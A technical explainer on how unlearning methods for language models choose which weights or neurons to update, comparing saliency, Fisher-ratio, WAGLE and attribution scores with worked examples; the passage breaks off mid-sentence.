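# Saliency and attribution masks for choosing which weights to update in language model unlearning

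## What a parameter mask does in unlearning

Machine unlearning removes chosen training data, or knowledge that came from it, from a trained model. In large language models, the usual targets are private details about people, copyrighted text, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The surest method is to retrain the model without the unwanted data, but retraining a large model for every request costs far too much. Developers therefore train the finished model a little further on an objective meant to remove the influence of that data.

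Ordinarily, this extra training can change every parameter, meaning all of the billions of numbers (mostly connection weights) the model computes with. This is called full-parameter unlearning, or "dense" unlearning in some papers. A parameter mask limits the training to some of the parameters by marking each one 1 or 0. Parameters marked 1 can change during unlearning, and the rest keep their values. There are several rules for choosing which parameters to mark 1, and most use a score for how strongly a parameter is related to the knowledge being unlearned.

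### The unlearning objective

An unlearning task begins with two sets of examples, usually questions with answers or passages of text. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set holds examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines success as the unlearned model behaving like one trained on the retain set alone. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) also requires forgetting to extend to paraphrases of the forget questions, and the procedure to take less compute than retraining.

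Most methods fold forgetting and retention into one minimization problem. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, write it as

minimize over θ: ℓ_f(D_f; θ) + λ ℓ_r(D_r; θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together and D_f and D_r for the forget and retain sets. The retain loss ℓ_r is as a rule the ordinary training loss, −log π_θ(y|x), with π_θ(y|x) the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. It is small while the model still predicts the retained answers well. The number λ ≥ 0 sets how much retention counts against forgetting; at λ = 0 nothing in the objective protects other abilities, and they degrade badly. Anyone comparing papers has to watch the sign. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, put a minus in front of the forget term, because their forget loss is the prediction error itself, which unlearning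 should raise. In the form above, the minus sits inside ℓ_f.

The methods differ mainly in ℓ_f. Gradient ascent, the simplest, sets ℓ_f = log π_θ(y|x), the training loss with its sign reversed, so that minimizing it makes the forget answers ever less likely. This loss has no lower bound, and Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on it alone soon produces gibberish, a failure they named catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference (GradDiff) is gradient ascent on the forget set together with ordinary training on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed for the collapse:

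ℓ_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)

Here π_ref is the model before unlearning and β is a positive constant. The loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient on an example shrinks toward zero once the answer has become much less likely than it was under π_ref. As β approaches zero, the gradient approaches that of gradient ascent. SimNPO, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Simplicity Prevails*, removes the comparison with the original model and instead divides the log-probability by the length of the answer. Preference optimization with refusals trains the model to answer the forget questions with "I do not know" or something similar.

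Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024), changes the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. At one layer, RMU pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a fixed random vector and penalizes any drift in the activations for harmless text.

Two test sets recur in this literature, TOFU and WMDP. TOFU, from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it unlearn 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors, called the forget set. Because the authors are fictitious, the model can learn these facts only from the fine-tuning data, and it takes little compute to produce a comparison model that never saw the forget set. *Grokked Models are Better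 Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed of the field. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical hazards, with 4,157 questions in a preprint and 3,668 in the conference version. It tests knowledge from pretraining, so no comparison model trained without that knowledge is available. Unlearning succeeds on WMDP if accuracy falls to near 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, while scores on general tests stay intact.

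### The masked update

Given a mask m and the original parameters θ_o, Jia and colleagues replace θ in the objective by

m ⊙ θ + (1 − m) ⊙ θ_o

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A parameter with a 1 in the mask takes its current, trainable value, and a parameter with a 0 takes its original value for good. The forget loss, the retain loss, λ and the data all stay as they were. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to θ picks up a factor m, so it is zero at every frozen entry. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, express the same restriction as a rule for each training step, θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η_k P u_k, in which u_k is the direction the optimizer proposes, η_k the step size, and P an operation that sets all unselected entries of u_k to zero.

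A model with three weights is enough to see the effect. Suppose its score for an answer it should forget is θ₁ + θ₂, and its score for an answer it should keep is θ₂ + θ₃. All three weights start at 1, so both scores start at 2. Take the square of the forget score as the forget loss, the squared distance of the other score from 2 as the retain loss, and λ = 1:

L = (θ₁ + θ₂)² + (θ₂ + θ₃ − 2)²

The gradient at the start is (4, 4, 0). With a step size of 0.1, one full-parameter step leads to (0.6, 0.6, 1), which lowers the forget score to 1.2 and the retained score to 1.6. Under the mask (1, 0, 0), the same step leads to (0.6, 1, 1), which lowers the forget score only to 1.6 but leaves the retained score unchanged. Training until the weights stop changing gives these end points.

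| Weights free to change | Final weights | Score to forget | Score to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | (−1/3, 1/3, 5/3) | 0 | 2 |
| θ₁ only | (−1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| θ₂ only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| θ₃ only | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The formula for L is the same in every row. In full-parameter unlearning, the retain loss eventually restores the retained score, but θ₃ moves from 1 to 5/3 in the process. If another ability depends on θ₃ and no retain example covers it, that ability changes without affecting the loss. Freeing θ₁ alone avoids this. Freeing θ₂ alone ends in a poor compromise because both answers depend on it, and freeing θ₃ alone achieves nothing. All three masks have a selection ratio (the share of candidate parameters marked 1) of one third. The weights in a real network do not separate so neatly, and whether anything like θ₁ exists for a given fact is an empirical question.

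### Mask units and value vectors

A mask unit is the smallest piece of a model that a mask selects as a whole. Few methods decide on each weight separately. *SIMU* (2025) lists earlier methods with units ranging from whole layers through neurons to single weights. WAGLE, by Jia and colleagues, selects single weights, while MemFlex selects modules. RMU's developers do not present it as a masking method, but they found it sufficient to update three consecutive layers, which amounts to a layer mask set by hand. Coarse units need fewer scores, but they also take in many weights that may have nothing to do with the target.

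Neurons are a popular choice because of a particular picture of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Each transformer layer contains an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position by itself. Leaving out constant terms, the output of an MLP for an input x is

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_nv_n, with a_i = f(x · k_i)

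The vector k_i holds the input weights of hidden neuron i, and the value vector v_i holds its output weights. The function f is a simple nonlinearity, and a_i is the neuron's activation. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) read this sum as a memory in which k_i detects a pattern in the text and v_i is what the layer contributes when the pattern occurs. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and showed human annotators the text fragments that activated each one most strongly. The annotators found at least one recognizable pattern for every neuron. MLPs also hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, so they are an obvious place to look for stored facts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the same decomposition.

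Value vectors are attractive for unlearning because a change to v_i alters the layer's output only in proportion to a_i. If a neuron is inactive on a retain prompt, rewriting its value vector leaves that layer's output for the same input unchanged. This is why Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, and Qian and colleagues both use the value vector as their mask unit. However, Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and that in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single value vector. Predictions mostly come from many neurons together, which makes it doubtful that a few neurons are dedicated to a single fact.

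### Pruning and LoRA

Pruning also uses masks of zeros and ones over the weights, but a zero in a pruning mask sets a weight to zero for every input, while a zero in an unlearning mask keeps the weight at its original value. Jia and colleagues score each weight by how scaling it from θ_i to (1 + μ)θ_i would change the forget loss, and μ = −1 is the case of pruning it. They also test pruning scores as an alternative way to choose which weights to update. Pruning scores rank weights by their importance to general performance, without using the forget set, so there is little reason to expect them to find the right weights for forgetting.

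LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, limits training differently from a mask. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds to it the product BA of two thin trainable matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this reduces the trainable numbers from 16.8 million to 65,536, or 0.4 per cent, but BA can still change every entry. LoRA therefore restricts the form of the change, while a mask restricts its location, so the two are not equivalent even with the same number of trainable numbers. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) uses LoRA alone to unlearn TOFU authors, and Qian and colleagues treat it as a competing place to intervene. The two methods can also be combined, as in MemFlex, which selects among LoRA modules.

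### What a mask should achieve, and the control it needs

Masking is used in the hope of two benefits, the first of which is less damage to other knowledge. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to unlearn 5 per cent of the fictitious authors in TOFU, answers about the retained fictitious authors deteriorated sharply, answers about real authors deteriorated less, and answers about general world facts hardly changed. RMU shows a similar pattern. It cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biological part of WMDP from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by only one point, but the MMLU scores for virology and computer security fell steeply. The knowledge that needs protecting is therefore the knowledge close to the target, which is also the most likely to share weights with it.

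The other hope is that a mask will help unlearning remove the stored knowledge and not just change the output. A model can stop giving an answer while its weights still contain what is needed to produce it, and Boglioni and colleagues cite the many attacks that recover "unlearned" facts as a sign that this happens often. The argument is that an update restricted to the weights that hold a fact has to alter the fact itself. This requires the mask to select the right weights, which researchers can check only where they have planted the knowledge in known weights. The update must also erase the knowledge in those weights, and a loss computed on the model's answers does not guarantee that.

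In their survey, Li and colleagues rate methods that locate knowledge before unlearning it highly for both preserving utility and robust forgetting, the only one of ten families to rate highly on both. These ratings are little evidence for the scoring rules unless someone has compared the scored masks with a random mask, which has the same units and selection ratio but places its ones at random. Updating fewer weights changes the result whichever weights are chosen. In a preliminary test by Jia and colleagues, updating a smaller share of the weights sharply weakened forgetting and better preserved the model's other abilities. A scored mask may therefore do less damage than full-parameter unlearning only because it updates fewer weights. Comparison with a random mask rules out that explanation if the objective, data and optimizer are also the same and several random masks are drawn to show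 how much the results vary by chance.

Lee and colleagues ran this control on TOFU with NPO, allowing updates to 10 per cent of the value vectors in two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. Random masks balanced forgetting and retention at least as well as masks from three published scoring rules, including WAGLE and MemFlex. Lee and colleagues had to adapt WAGLE and MemFlex to score value vectors, so the result does not show how the published versions of those two methods perform.

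## Scoring individual weights

Most rules for scoring individual weights use one or more of three numbers: the weight's value θ_i, the gradient of the forget loss, f_i = ∂ℓ_f/∂θ_i, and the gradient of the retain loss, r_i = ∂ℓ_r/∂θ_i. Developers compute the gradients once, on the model before unlearning, and combine the numbers into one score. The mask is 1 for the highest-scoring weights. Each gradient describes only the effect of moving one weight slightly while the others stay fixed, so each score is a guess about an update that will move many weights much further.

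### The absolute forget gradient

The simplest rule comes from image models. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, adapted the idea of saliency maps, which use gradients to show which pixels influenced a classifier's decision, and applied it to weights. Their mask is

m_i = 1 if |f_i| ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The procedure averages the gradient over the forget set, takes absolute values and updates only the weights whose values are at or above the threshold τ. Fan and colleagues found that the median works well enough as the threshold, which means updating half the weights.

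The loss used for scoring can differ from the loss used for unlearning. Fan and colleagues scored weights with the gradient-ascent loss but then unlearned by training on wrong labels for the forget images. The training loss and its negative give the same score because scoring takes the absolute value. *FIRM* (Shah, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), which handles forget and retain data held by several separate owners, also scores weights with the ordinary language-modelling loss, even where the owners unlearn with RMU.

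On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, SalUn's results after forgetting 10 per cent of the training images were on average 1.15 percentage points away from those of a retrained model. Training on wrong labels with every weight free to change was 7.15 points away. In an image generator, Fan and colleagues also tried random masks, which produced some noisy pictures and damaged some classes that should have stayed intact. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) later reported a stricter comparison in image classifiers, using the same objective, learning rate and number of epochs for every mask. The forgotten class was as easy to recover from the network's internal activations after saliency masking as after random masking or no masking. Saliency masks for different classes also overlapped heavily.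 A large |f_i| therefore seems to mark weights that matter for images in general at least as much as weights tied to one class.

*WSS-CL* (Tran and Le, 2025) replaces the mask's zeros and ones with a continuous value, |2(σ(f_i) − 0.5)|, where σ is the sigmoid function, and multiplies each weight's gradient by it. For small gradients, this value is close to |f_i|/2. It ranks the weights exactly as SalUn does, but lets every weight with a nonzero gradient change. Fan and colleagues tried their own soft mask, which did no better than the hard threshold.

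### Scoring with NPO or SimNPO

In language models the forget loss is often NPO, and one might expect NPO to single out different weights from gradient ascent. For a mask computed before unlearning begins, it makes no difference. Write ρ for the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) inside the NPO loss. Differentiating the loss gives

∇ℓ_NPO = w ∇log π_θ(y|x), with w = 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

The factor ∇log π_θ(y|x) is the gradient of the gradient-ascent loss, so NPO only multiplies each example's gradient by a weight w. Before unlearning, the model and its reference are the same, so ρ = 1 and w = 1 for every example and any β. The two losses then have the same f_i, so any rule built on f_i gives the same first mask for both.

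The agreement ends once training starts. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) points out that w falls as the model assigns less probability to an answer. If the log-probability of a 20-token answer has dropped by one per token and β = 0.1, w is about 0.24. A mask recomputed then would depend mostly on the examples that the model has not yet unlearned.

The result also requires the reference to be the starting model. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) meets this requirement, since its reference is the model trained on the entire dataset. In *MMUNLEARNER*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe their NPO baseline as using a reference fine-tuned only on the retain set. Such a reference should give the forget answers a lower probability than the starting model does. In that case, w starts between 1 and 2 and varies across examples,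 so the first mask can differ from gradient ascent's.

SimNPO has no reference model, and its weighting is uneven from the start. Leaving out an optional constant, its gradient is

∇ℓ_SimNPO = (2/|y|) · p^β / (1 + p^β) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the geometric mean of their probabilities. Short answers count for more. Take a forget set with two answers, of 10 and 40 tokens, that the model finds equally probable per token, and two weights. Let the gradient of the log-probability be (1, 0) for the short answer and (0, 3) for the long one. Gradient ascent and NPO average these to (0.5, 1.5), so saliency selects the second weight. SimNPO divides by length first, which gives values in the proportion 0.1 to 0.075, and saliency selects the first. If all the answers have the same length and the same p, the masks agree again. Gradient ascent has the same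 dependence on length when the code averages the loss over each answer's tokens, so two implementations of "gradient ascent saliency" can disagree for this reason alone.

### Weight times gradient, and Wanda

The pruning method SNIP multiplies each weight θ_i by its gradient f_i and ranks weights by |θ_i f_i|, a first-order estimate of how much the forget loss changes when the weight is set to zero. More generally, scaling θ_i to (1 + μ)θ_i changes the loss by about μθ_i f_i. SNIP therefore compares weights by the effect of the same proportional change to each, while saliency compares them by the effect of the same absolute change.

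The proportional comparison is clearly the relevant one for pruning, but less obviously so for unlearning, because the usual optimizers do not move weights in proportion to their size. SNIP gives a weight near zero a score near zero however strongly the forget loss depends on it, yet an unlearning step could move that weight a long way. Scores based on the predicted effect of the update itself avoid this mismatch.

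Two other pruning scores appear in the literature as alternatives, and neither contains a gradient. Magnitude pruning ranks weights by |θ_i|. Wanda, a pruning method designed for language models, scores the weight in row i and column j of a matrix by

|W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the norm of the j-th input to that matrix over a sample of text. Wanda compares weights only within the same row. A weight of 0.5 whose input has norm 2 scores the same as a weight of 0.1 whose input has norm 10. The score estimates how much a weight contributes to its layer's output. Like other pruning scores it ignores the forget set, and computing it on forget text would not help much, since weights that carry ordinary grammar are active there too.

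Speed is hardly a reason to use Wanda here. On a seven-billion-parameter model, Jia and colleagues measured 0.6 minutes for a Wanda mask and 4.2 minutes for a WAGLE mask, which needs gradients. By comparison, the unlearning run itself took about 30 minutes.

### Dividing by the retain gradient

None of the scores so far uses the retain set. A natural way to bring it in is to divide, so that a weight scores highly only if it matters more for the forget set than for the retain set. Huo and colleagues do this for models that take both images and text. They want the model to stop recognizing a person in a picture while it can still answer written questions about that person. Their forget set consists of picture questions about the person. The set to preserve contains written questions about the same person, along with questions about other people, so it tells the score to protect knowledge very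 close to the target. The mask is

m_i = 1 if f_i² / r_i² ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

The squares in this formula make no difference, because the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when |f_i| exceeds |r_i|. Squaring would not change a ranking either. Because the threshold is fixed, Huo and colleagues do not choose the selection ratio in advance. The selection ratio depends on the relative size of the two losses' gradients, and so also on how well the model already fits each set.

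FILA, the adapter method from *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, uses a similar-looking ratio in which the squares do matter. Its basic quantity is the empirical Fisher information of a weight on a dataset D of n examples:

F_i(D) = (1/n) Σ_x (∂ℓ(x; θ)/∂θ_i)²

FILA scores each weight by F_i(D_f)/F_i(D_r). It divides by F_i(D_r) because reproducing a memorized passage takes general fluency as well as memory, and unlearning should remove only the memory. FILA uses the score to set the starting values of a LoRA adapter rather than to build a mask, so the adapter begins with the part of each matrix that matters most for the forget set. To reduce computation, it gives all the weights in a matrix row the same importance. A hard mask built from the same ratio would be a simple variation.

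Huo and colleagues' formula, as written, squares the gradient of the whole dataset, which is an average over examples. FILA squares each example's gradient first and averages afterwards. The two are related by

average of squares = (average)² + variance

Suppose the forget set has two examples. Weight P has gradients of 1 and −1 on them, and weight Q has a gradient of 0.3 on both. Squaring the average gradient gives 0 for P and 0.09 for Q, so Q ranks first. Averaging the squared gradients gives 1 for P and 0.09 for Q, so P ranks first. Both answers depend heavily on P, but their gradients cancel, so a first gradient step on the whole forget set would not change it. The squared average therefore better describes the first update, while the average of squares better describes which weights the individual answers depend on.

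Batching can blur the difference between the average of squared gradients and the square of the average gradient, which is easy to miss. If the code computes one gradient for a random batch of b examples, squares it, and averages over batches, the expected result is the squared average gradient plus the variance divided by b. At a batch size of 32, only 1/32 of the variance remains. Computing the average of squares requires a separate gradient for each example. Shah and colleagues average the loss over an example's tokens, square the resulting gradient, and then average over examples, so gradients from tokens within one answer can still cancel out.

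In image classifiers, the choice of score made little difference to which weights were selected. Habbati and colleagues compared SalUn's mask with one that allows updates to the half of the weights with the highest Fisher information on the forget class. Of the weights that at least one mask selected, 83 to 94 per cent were in both, compared with about 33 per cent expected for two random masks of that size. However, about 92 per cent of the squared forget gradient on CIFAR-10 was in the network's last layers, so any gradient-based score would select weights there. The overlap may not be as high in a language model, or when the score's denominator includes a retain gradient.

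Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fisher Information Estimation and Efficiency for LoRA-based LLM Unlearning*, object to FILA's score for a different reason. Fisher information equals the variance of the gradient only if the average gradient is zero. A forget set differs from the training data as a whole, so its average gradient is generally not zero. Their method, VILA, subtracts the squared average gradient and divides the forget variance by the retain variance. In the example above, P has a forget variance of 1 and Q has a forget variance of 0. A weight that every forget example pushes equally hard in the same direction therefore gets the lowest possible score, even though gradient ascent would move it at once. Kim and colleagues still report that the correction clearly improves unlearning.

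The objection that FILA takes too much compute is easier to accept. On TOFU with a seven-billion-parameter model, computing FILA's scores took 0.25 GPU hours for forgetting 1 per cent of the data and 9.1 hours for 10 per cent, while retraining the model without the forget set took about 2.1 hours. VILA attaches a random LoRA adapter to each matrix, computes gradient variances only for the adapter's two thin matrices, and multiplies those variances to estimate a score for every weight. This is up to 40 times faster, but the scores are much coarser because the thin matrices hold so few numbers.

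### How WAGLE derives its score

WAGLE, from Jia and colleagues, subtracts a retain term where the Fisher methods divide by one. The derivation starts from a thought experiment. Multiply weight i by 1 + μ for some small μ, let the model readjust so that it does as well as possible on the retain set with that factor in place, and then see how much the forget loss has changed. Let ε be a list of factors, one per weight, all equal to 1 except for ε_i = 1 + μ. The score is then

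ℓ_f(ε ⊙ θ*(ε)) − ℓ_f(θ_o), where θ*(ε) minimizes ℓ_r(ε ⊙ θ) over θ

This is a two-level problem because evaluating the outer forget loss requires solving an inner minimization. Solving it exactly for each weight would take billions of training runs, so Jia and colleagues approximate it in three steps.

The first is a linear approximation. For small μ, the forget loss changes by roughly μ Σ_j f_j d(ε_jθ*_j)/dε_i, where the sum runs over all weights and ε_jθ*_j is the effective value of weight j. For j = i, the product rule gives the derivative as θ_i + dθ*_i/dε_i. The first term comes from the scaling and the second from the readjustment.

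The second step finds the readjustment, which Jia and colleagues call the implicit gradient. At the inner minimum, the gradient of the retain loss with respect to θ is zero, and it has to stay zero as ε changes. Differentiating this condition with respect to ε gives

dθ*/dε = −M H⁻¹

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss with respect to θ, and M holds the mixed second derivatives with respect to ε and θ.

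For seven billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. The third step therefore assumes H = γI: the retain loss has the same curvature γ in every weight, and no two weights interact. Jia and colleagues also replace M with a diagonal matrix of the retain gradients. This leaves dθ*_i/dε_i ≈ −r_i/γ and no effect on any other weight. Dropping the common factor μ, and a smaller term in μ², gives the final score:

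S_i = f_i (θ_i − r_i/γ)

WAGLE ranks the weights by |S_i| and updates only the highest-ranked ones. The score S_i expands to f_iθ_i − f_i r_i/γ, where the first term is the SNIP score and the second is meant to account for retention.

WAGLE's formula does not follow from the two-level problem as stated. If a weight is multiplied by 1.01, dividing it by 1.01 restores the retain loss. This also returns the effective weight to its old value, so the forget loss does not change and the exact score of every weight is zero. The formula gives a different answer because it uses a simplified M. Under the same curvature assumption, the product rule makes each diagonal entry of M equal to r_i + γθ_i. The readjustment is then −r_i/γ − θ_i, and its second term cancels the θ_i in the score. This leaves −f_i r_i/γ, which is zero at a minimum of the retain loss.

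Even if one accepts the simplified M, the derivation assumes that the original model minimizes the retain loss. At a minimum, every r_i is zero and WAGLE's score reduces to SNIP's, so the retention term can be nonzero only to the extent that this assumption fails. For actual pruning, where μ = −1, the two retention terms cancel if the μ² term is kept, which again leaves only the forget term, −f_iθ_i. WAGLE's score is therefore better understood as a heuristic, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments. It may still be useful, as Jia and colleagues report better forgetting with it than with full-parameter unlearning.

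### The choice of γ

Jia and colleagues set γ to 10⁻⁶ for TOFU and WMDP, 10⁴ for unlearning the Harry Potter books, and 10⁶ for detoxification, which trains a model not to produce toxic replies. They explain the wide range by how well the retain set represents the training data. TOFU's retain set is the rest of the fine-tuning data, which the model already fits well. The retain gradients are therefore small, and they infer that the curvature γ is small too. For Harry Potter the retain set is C4, a large collection of web text that represents the model's fine-tuning data poorly, so they argue for a larger γ. Consistent with this, forgetting improved on TOFU in their experiments as γ fell relative to the norm of the retain gradient, while a large γ worked better for Harry Potter. The explanation is less convincing for WMDP, which has the same γ as TOFU even though its retain set, text unrelated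 to the hazards, sounds closer to C4.

Because the formula divides by γ, a small γ makes the retention term large. In a model with seven billion weights whose retain gradient has a norm of 1, a typical r_i is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. With γ = 10⁻⁶, the retention term r_i/γ is then about 12, which is 600 times a weight of 0.02. Even with a gradient norm of 0.01, it would be six times that weight. On TOFU and WMDP, WAGLE must therefore rank weights largely by |f_i r_i|, the product of the two gradients, and the weights' own values hardly matter. With γ at 10⁴ or 10⁶, the retention term is negligible, so on Harry Potter and detoxification WAGLE is in practice SNIP applied to the forget loss, and the retain set has almost no influence on the mask.

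The product |f_i r_i| is largest for weights that matter to both sets. These are nearly the opposite of the weights that score highly on the Fisher ratio, and of those Jia and colleagues set out to find, which are crucial for forgetting but have little effect on the model's other abilities. Ranking by magnitude also discards the sign of the product. One small step can lower both losses if f_i and r_i have the same sign, but the losses conflict at that weight if the signs differ. One possible defence of this score is that when the mask selects shared weights, training on the retain loss can repair damage as it occurs, since it too can change only the selected weights.

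The paper also defines γ inconsistently. The main text sets the Hessian to γI, but the appendix sets it to (1/γ)I and still derives a factor of 1/γ, when the correct factor would be γ. The appendix's definition would swap the effects of small and large values, and the explanation of the settings makes sense only under the main text's definition. Anyone reusing these values should check how γ enters the score in the code Jia and colleagues released on GitHub.

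### Four weights under each rule

The rules disagree in an example with four weights, where the mask can select two to update. The WAGLE columns give absolute values.

| Weight | θ_i | f_i | r_i | Saliency | Weight × gradient | Squared ratio | WAGLE, γ = 0.01 | WAGLE, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 40,000 | 0.08 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 1.44 | 29.94 | 0.057 |
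| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 9 | 2.76 | 0.240 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 1,600 | 0.38 | 0.020 |
| Selected | | | | B, D | C, A | A, D | B, C | C, A |

Saliency selects B because it has the largest forget gradient, even though the retain loss also depends most on B. Weight times gradient drops B and D because those weights are small. The squared ratio drops B and C, which have the largest retain gradients. If Huo and colleagues' threshold of 1 replaced the fixed number of weights, all four could be updated, since every ratio is above 1.

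WAGLE with γ = 0.01 selects the two weights that the squared ratio excludes. At γ = 100 it gives the same result as weight times gradient. Between these values, the two terms of the score can cancel, so the selection does not change gradually. At γ = 0.125, r_i/γ for C is exactly 0.8, the same as the weight, so C scores zero and ranks last, although it is in the top two at both ends of the range. The mask becomes B and A. D, which has the second-largest forget gradient and a small retain gradient, is not selected at any value of γ.

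The squared ratio can be misleading when the retain gradient is very small. A ranks first only because its measured retain gradient is 0.001. If the true value were 0.011, its ratio would fall from 40,000 to about 330, and D would rank above it. A weight with a forget gradient of 0.0002 and a retain gradient of 0.000001 would also score 40,000, although changing it slightly would barely affect either loss. Adding a small constant to the denominator reduces both problems, but the constant has to be chosen.

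## Scoring neurons, modules and circuits

A mask over single weights needs billions of scores, while LLaMA-2-7B has only 352,256 MLP neurons. Each neuron's activation varies with the input, so several rules for choosing neurons estimate either how much the model's answer depends on the activation or how large the activation is. Rules for rows, modules and circuits mostly compare how the same unit behaves on two kinds of text.

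### Integrating gradients along an activation

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, wanted to remove private names and phone numbers from BERT, a small model that fills in masked words, after training it on the Enron company's emails. They looked for "privacy neurons" in its MLP layers. Take a text with n private tokens masked out, and let a be one neuron's activation on it. Let P_i(b) be the probability of the i-th private token when the experimenter forces that activation to the value b, and P_i′(b) the slope of this probability. The attribution score is

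(a/m) Σ_j Σ_i P_i′(ja/m) / P_i(ja/m), with j running from 1 to m and i from 1 to n

DEPN raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in m = 20 equal steps. At each step, it sums the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities with respect to that activation. It sums over tokens because a phone number spans several, and the attribution rule that Wu and colleagues built on could handle only one.

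Suppose a neuron has activation 2, and two private tokens have probabilities P₁(b) = 0.1 + 0.2b and P₂(b) = 0.4 + 0.1b. Four steps are enough to illustrate the sum.

| Activation b | P₁ | P₁′/P₁ | P₂ | P₂′/P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The eight ratios add up to 3.34, and multiplying by a/m = 0.5 gives a score of 1.67. Twenty steps would give 1.93. The limit for ever smaller steps is 2.01, which is the log-probability of the two tokens at the actual activation minus their log-probability at zero. A single gradient taken at the actual activation and multiplied by it gives only 1.13, because the curve has flattened by then. (Wu and colleagues derive their formula from the probability of the whole text, but their last step drops a factor, so the result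 belongs to the log-probability.)

The score therefore estimates the effect of setting the neuron's activation to zero, which DEPN then does to the z highest-scoring neurons, without any training. For one neuron, two forward passes would give the exact effect. Gradients save work only if one scales all the neurons in a layer together. In the 12-layer BERT-base, this takes 240 gradient computations per text, compared with about 737,000 for scaling its 36,864 neurons one by one. But scaling them together divides the effect of zeroing the whole layer among its neurons, so the scores no longer match the effects of zeroing single neurons.

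DEPN needs the private texts but no retain data, so a neuron that helps with phone numbers in general can score as highly as one that helps only with the number to be removed. Wu and colleagues measured leakage by exposure, which rises by one each time the true number's rank among all possible numbers halves. Silencing 200 neurons lowered the average exposure of 20 phone numbers from 15.54 to 9.78, while perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on other emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. However, silencing 200 random neurons lowered exposure to 12.48, more than half of that reduction, and left perplexity at 3.07. A number with an exposure of 9.78 also still ranks in about the top 0.1 per cent of candidates.

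To handle many texts at once, DEPN counts how many texts give each neuron a top score and silences the neurons with the highest counts. This worked badly for 1,000 phone numbers, where silencing 2,000 neurons lowered exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03 and raised perplexity to 3.81. One likely reason is that the count favours neurons that many texts share, which probably do general work such as producing digits.

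The score also misses duplicated knowledge. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer, silencing one changes nothing, so both score close to zero. The score doesn't cover attention weights.

*SIMU* applies the same kind of attribution to models that generate text from left to right by turning each question-answer pair into a series of next-token predictions. A neuron enters the mask if its score is above a chosen fraction t of the highest score in its layer. DEPN ranks neurons across the whole network, and most of those it found were in BERT's last three layers. SIMU's threshold instead selects neurons in every layer, including any layer that has little to do with the forget set, and the share of neurons selected depends on how far the top score in each layer exceeds the others.

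SIMU then fine-tunes the selected neurons with gradient difference, which does use retain data. It also leaves the attention projections trainable. In LLaMA-2-7B, the attention matrices hold about 2.1 billion weights, so much of the unlearning could take place outside the neuron mask.

SIMU's published formula also has a sign problem. It integrates the gradient of the loss, −log P, so neurons that make a forget answer more likely get negative scores, and the highest scores go to neurons that make it less likely. Unless the code reverses the sign, the mask selects the wrong neurons.

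In *FaithUn*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose a related method, KLUE, which adds regularization to the attribution step. KLUE fine-tunes only the neurons it links to the target knowledge, using selected samples that the model has not yet forgotten.

### Ranking neurons by how strongly they fire

Activation-based rules need only forward passes. The simplest ranks neurons by their activity on the forget text, and Lee and colleagues included an activation-based rule in their comparison with random masks. Like Wanda computed on forget text, such a ranking also favours units that do general work. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, therefore use a ratio:

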